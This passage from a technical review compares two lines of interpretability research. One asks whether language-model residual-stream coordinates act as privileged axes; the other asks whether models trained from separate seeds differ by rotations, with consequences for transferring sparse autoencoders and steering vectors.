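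A general increase in similarity can't easily explain this. In all but the smallest models, the native and random scores both peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered, while the difference between them slowly grew.

Adam's separate scaling of each weight is one possible cause, and de Varda and colleagues propose that MLP neurons could also contribute. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to much the same things as they do. Separately trained models can develop similar MLP neurons, so some of their coordinates would then be similar too. One could test this by checking whether the coordinates that match best across models are those that receive strong input from only a few neurons.

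### Whether outlier coordinates could produce the advantage

De Varda and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations inflated their results, so they left out the first token of each sentence and any final punctuation mark or special token. But they don't report results with the outlier coordinates removed, and those coordinates can be large on ordinary tokens too.

An outlier coordinate could make the native axes correlate better than rotated ones even if it represented nothing. Suppose that one of 1,280 coordinates has a standard deviation across sentences 20 times that of each of the others. After a random rotation, about a quarter of a typical axis's variance comes from that coordinate. If the coordinate is unrelated to the target, this lowers the axis's correlation with the target by about 13%, whereas the other 1,279 native axes are unaffected. The researchers measured a fall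 of only 8% between models.

The example may overstate the risk. An outlier that keeps nearly the same value on every sentence has almost no effect, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, and the best rotated axis will tend to be one that contains little of the outlier. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before rotating would also remove the problem. De Varda and colleagues do standardise the coordinates, but they don't make clear whether they do so before the rotation or after it, when it would not change a correlation. Repeating the analysis without the few most variable coordinates would show whether they affect the result.

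Their other checks support the result. Across four depths and eight kinds of target, the average advantage was positive in all 32 combinations and statistically significant in 28. The result does not depend on the choice of voxels, but it weakens slightly when only positive correlations count, and the advantage on the 243-sentence brain data becomes marginal. They attribute this to the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all the coordinates rise and fall together along one shared direction. A random rotation gives some axes the opposite sign, so the rotated axes can match voxels of either sign while the native ones cannot.

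### Larger effects in vision and hearing

The matching score comes from research on the senses. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that native axes are consistent between people, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of those networks and of sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation than the coordinates of language models do.

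They suggest that language might be responsible. A language model has to use the same vector for grammar, word meaning and reasoning, which could favour mixed responses. However, the comparison is also between different kinds of unit, since convolutional image networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit and the residual stream does not.

Several results from vision suggest that the nonlinear function influences which axes a network uses. Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding them either for matching the axes of a reference network or for departing from them. The networks that matched the reference were more accurate at every layer tested. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that when the nonlinear function favours a different set of axes, activations cluster around those axes instead. Robinson (2025), however, concludes that whether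 specialised, brain-like neurons emerge depends on properties of the training and not strictly on the architecture.

There is no good evidence for privileged axes in the residual streams of image transformers, which also suggests that the type of unit explains more of the difference than language does. A better test would be to apply the matching score to the MLP neurons of the same 12 language models, since this would hold the training text and the model fixed.

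### Nine models related by rotations

McCann asks whether a sparse autoencoder made for one model works on another. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which reads a stream vector and works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of those features. Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals. Perfect copies score 1, always guessing the average vector scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

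In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann trained autoencoders on one Pythia-70m model and applied them to eight others with different random seeds, at seven points in the stream. From the third layer onwards, the average explained variance was negative, falling as low as −2.11. McCann then ran the same texts through both models of each pair and computed the rotation *R* that minimises the total squared distance between *AR* and *B*, where the rows of *A* and *B* are the two models' vectors with their averages subtracted. The exact solution is *R* = *LM*ᵀ, where *LSM*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *A*ᵀ*B*. After this rotation, the autoencoders explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance without retraining.

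These scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they appear. On a small model trained to process brackets, McCann found that the autoencoders also scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. An autoencoder can therefore score well on vectors that vary along the same directions as real activations, even if they don't contain the features it learned. A rotation that lines up the main directions of variation would restore much of the score.

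A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. Before the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was at most 0.075. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15 to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. The rotation therefore makes the features match much better, but the streams are not simply rotated copies of each other.

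Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. In the middle layers, autoencoders trained separately on two models had decoder directions that matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the streams are randomly rotated, their feature directions should be too, and among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given one would have a similarity of only about 0.16. McCann concludes that the decoders transfer between models and the encoders do not. But the autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and their decoders may have changed little during training, in which case the high similarity would not be evidence about the language models.

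### Whether the two findings conflict

Neither paper discusses the other, so the analysis that follows is an independent one, based on their published figures.

Taken literally, the findings conflict. Both studies include 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their training seed. If the rotation between two such models were uniformly random, the native axes would on average match no better than rotated ones, but de Varda and colleagues found a small advantage for the native axes at every model size. Whether the results really conflict depends on whether McCann's tests could have detected an advantage that small.

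The first test measures how far *R* is from the identity matrix *I*, which would leave every coordinate unchanged. For a rotation in *d* dimensions, the squared distance is 2*d* minus twice the sum of *R*'s diagonal entries. A random rotation has a diagonal sum near zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be √1,024 = 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99. But the diagonal only shows whether coordinate 17 in one model matches coordinate 17 in the other. We have no reason to expect such a match, because the random starting weights and Adam treat all coordinates alike. If the second model had the same coordinates in a random order, about one would keep its place by chance, and the distance would be 31.97.

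The second test compares the angles through which *R* turns its separate planes with those of random rotations, and finds no difference. It would also find almost no difference if *R* only reordered the coordinates. A reordering moves coordinates around in cycles, and a cycle of 100 coordinates produces 100 evenly spaced angles. A random reordering of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles, so its angles depart from an even spread by at most about 1.4%, while the test would need a gap of about 6% to reject randomness. Applying the same rotation to both models also leaves the angles unchanged, so they contain no information about how *R* relates to the native axes.

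Only the third test is relevant to the question. McCann looked for the reordering closest to *R* and found it at a distance of 29.6. This distance equals 32√(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of the 512 entries of *R* that link each coordinate to its partner.

| Relation between the two models | Average matched entry *m* | Distance to the nearest reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates in a different order | 1 | 0 |
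| Each coordinate half aligned with a partner | 0.5 | 22.6 |
| Rotations that McCann fitted | 0.144 | 29.6 |
| Random rotation | at most 0.134 | at least 29.8 |
| Random rotation, with sign changes allowed | at most 0.144 | at least 29.6 |

The last two rows are estimates. The entries of a random rotation in 512 dimensions have a typical size of 0.044, and the largest of 512 such entries is about three times that. Allowing sign changes doubles the number of candidates and raises the largest value slightly. Both rows pair each coordinate with its best match, even if two coordinates share it. Requiring a different match for each coordinate, as a reordering does, would increase the distances slightly.

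With a distance of 29.6, the two models cannot have the same coordinates in a different order, or even be close to half aligned. But McCann reports no simulated value for random rotations, and the estimates suggest that the fitted rotations may be slightly closer to a reordering than random ones would be, particularly if the search did not allow sign changes.

An advantage as small as the one de Varda and colleagues measured would barely change this distance. By the end of training, the native axes of their Pythia models scored 0.014 higher than random axes. If the average matched entry rose by the same amount, from 0.134 to 0.148, the distance would fall from 29.8 to 29.5, a drop of less than 1% and similar to the effect of allowing sign changes. The conversion is rough because a correlation equals an entry of *R* only if the stream varies equally in all directions, which it does not.

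The unequal variation also makes part of *R* unreliable. Where the two streams share little variation, the amounts in *S* are close to zero, and noise largely determines the corresponding part of *R*. If 100 directions held nearly all the variation two models shared, the fit would be close to arbitrary in the other 412. That part of *R* would look random even if the coordinates did correspond. This noise would hardly affect the autoencoders' scores, because explained variance depends mostly on the directions with the most variation.

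The two findings are therefore compatible if the relation between separately trained models is close to a random rotation, with a slight tendency for coordinates to match. This would rule out only the claim that the rotation is exactly uniform, which McCann's tests don't establish. Applying the matching score to the same nine models would test this explanation directly, as would comparing the largest entries of the fitted rotations with those of simulated ones, with the same search and sign rule applied to both.

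### Consequences for interpretability methods

The advantage over rotated axes justifies examining coordinates individually, but not trusting them very far. Rotated axes do nearly as well on average, so any claim about a single coordinate still requires showing that it does better than the best of them. A coordinate's label also transfers poorly between models, because even the matched coordinate in another model of the same design would typically share only about 9% of its variance. De Varda and colleagues never altered a coordinate, so their results address whether coordinates recur and what they represent, but leave open whether the model uses any coordinate on its own.

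Coordinate labels carry over better within a single training run. McCann fitted a rotation between the step 3,000 and step 143,000 checkpoints of one Pythia-70m model, at one layer, and its distance from the identity was 16.81. The same formula gives an average diagonal entry of 0.72, compared with about zero between separate models. So a coordinate keeps much of its early role, although an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint still failed on the other until McCann applied the rotation.

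Sparse autoencoders, which learn their own directions, are difficult to transfer to another model. Fitting a rotation is a first step that takes little compute, but many features still respond differently afterwards. A researcher would therefore have to check each feature's description in the new model, even if the autoencoder reconstructs activations well.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, raise the same problem. McCann made three in one Pythia-70m model, for sentiment, for the choice between names and for the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other models. They changed the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure covers only the size of the change, not whether a vector had the opposite effect. The vectors may have disrupted the other models because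 they pointed in unrelated directions there. McCann also states in the abstract that one rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but tested only unrotated vectors. Those failed to transfer, which is a reason to try rotating them.

Many standard measures of similarity ignore rotation. Representational similarity analysis, for example, compares the distances between a model's vectors for different sentences with the corresponding distances in another model or in a brain. Such measures suit the residual stream fairly well, because most of the agreement between models remains after rotation, but they can miss changes in the axes. In the larger Pythia models, this kind of similarity between models trained from different seeds rose throughout training, while the matching score peaked early and then fell. Khosla and colleagues report that, in vision and hearing, scores that depend on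 the axes can separate models of the brain that standard measures barely distinguish.

More flexible measures, which allow one representation to be transformed before it is compared with the other, can hide larger differences. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that even with very large sets of human judgements, an overly flexible measure can fail to identify the model that produced the data. The hypothesis that the geometry of well-trained networks converges has been influential, but much later work argues that it does not always hold (Mineault, 2026, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*). A researcher comparing two language models would learn more by reporting both a measure that ignores rotation and one that depends on the axes, with random rotations as the baseline for the second.
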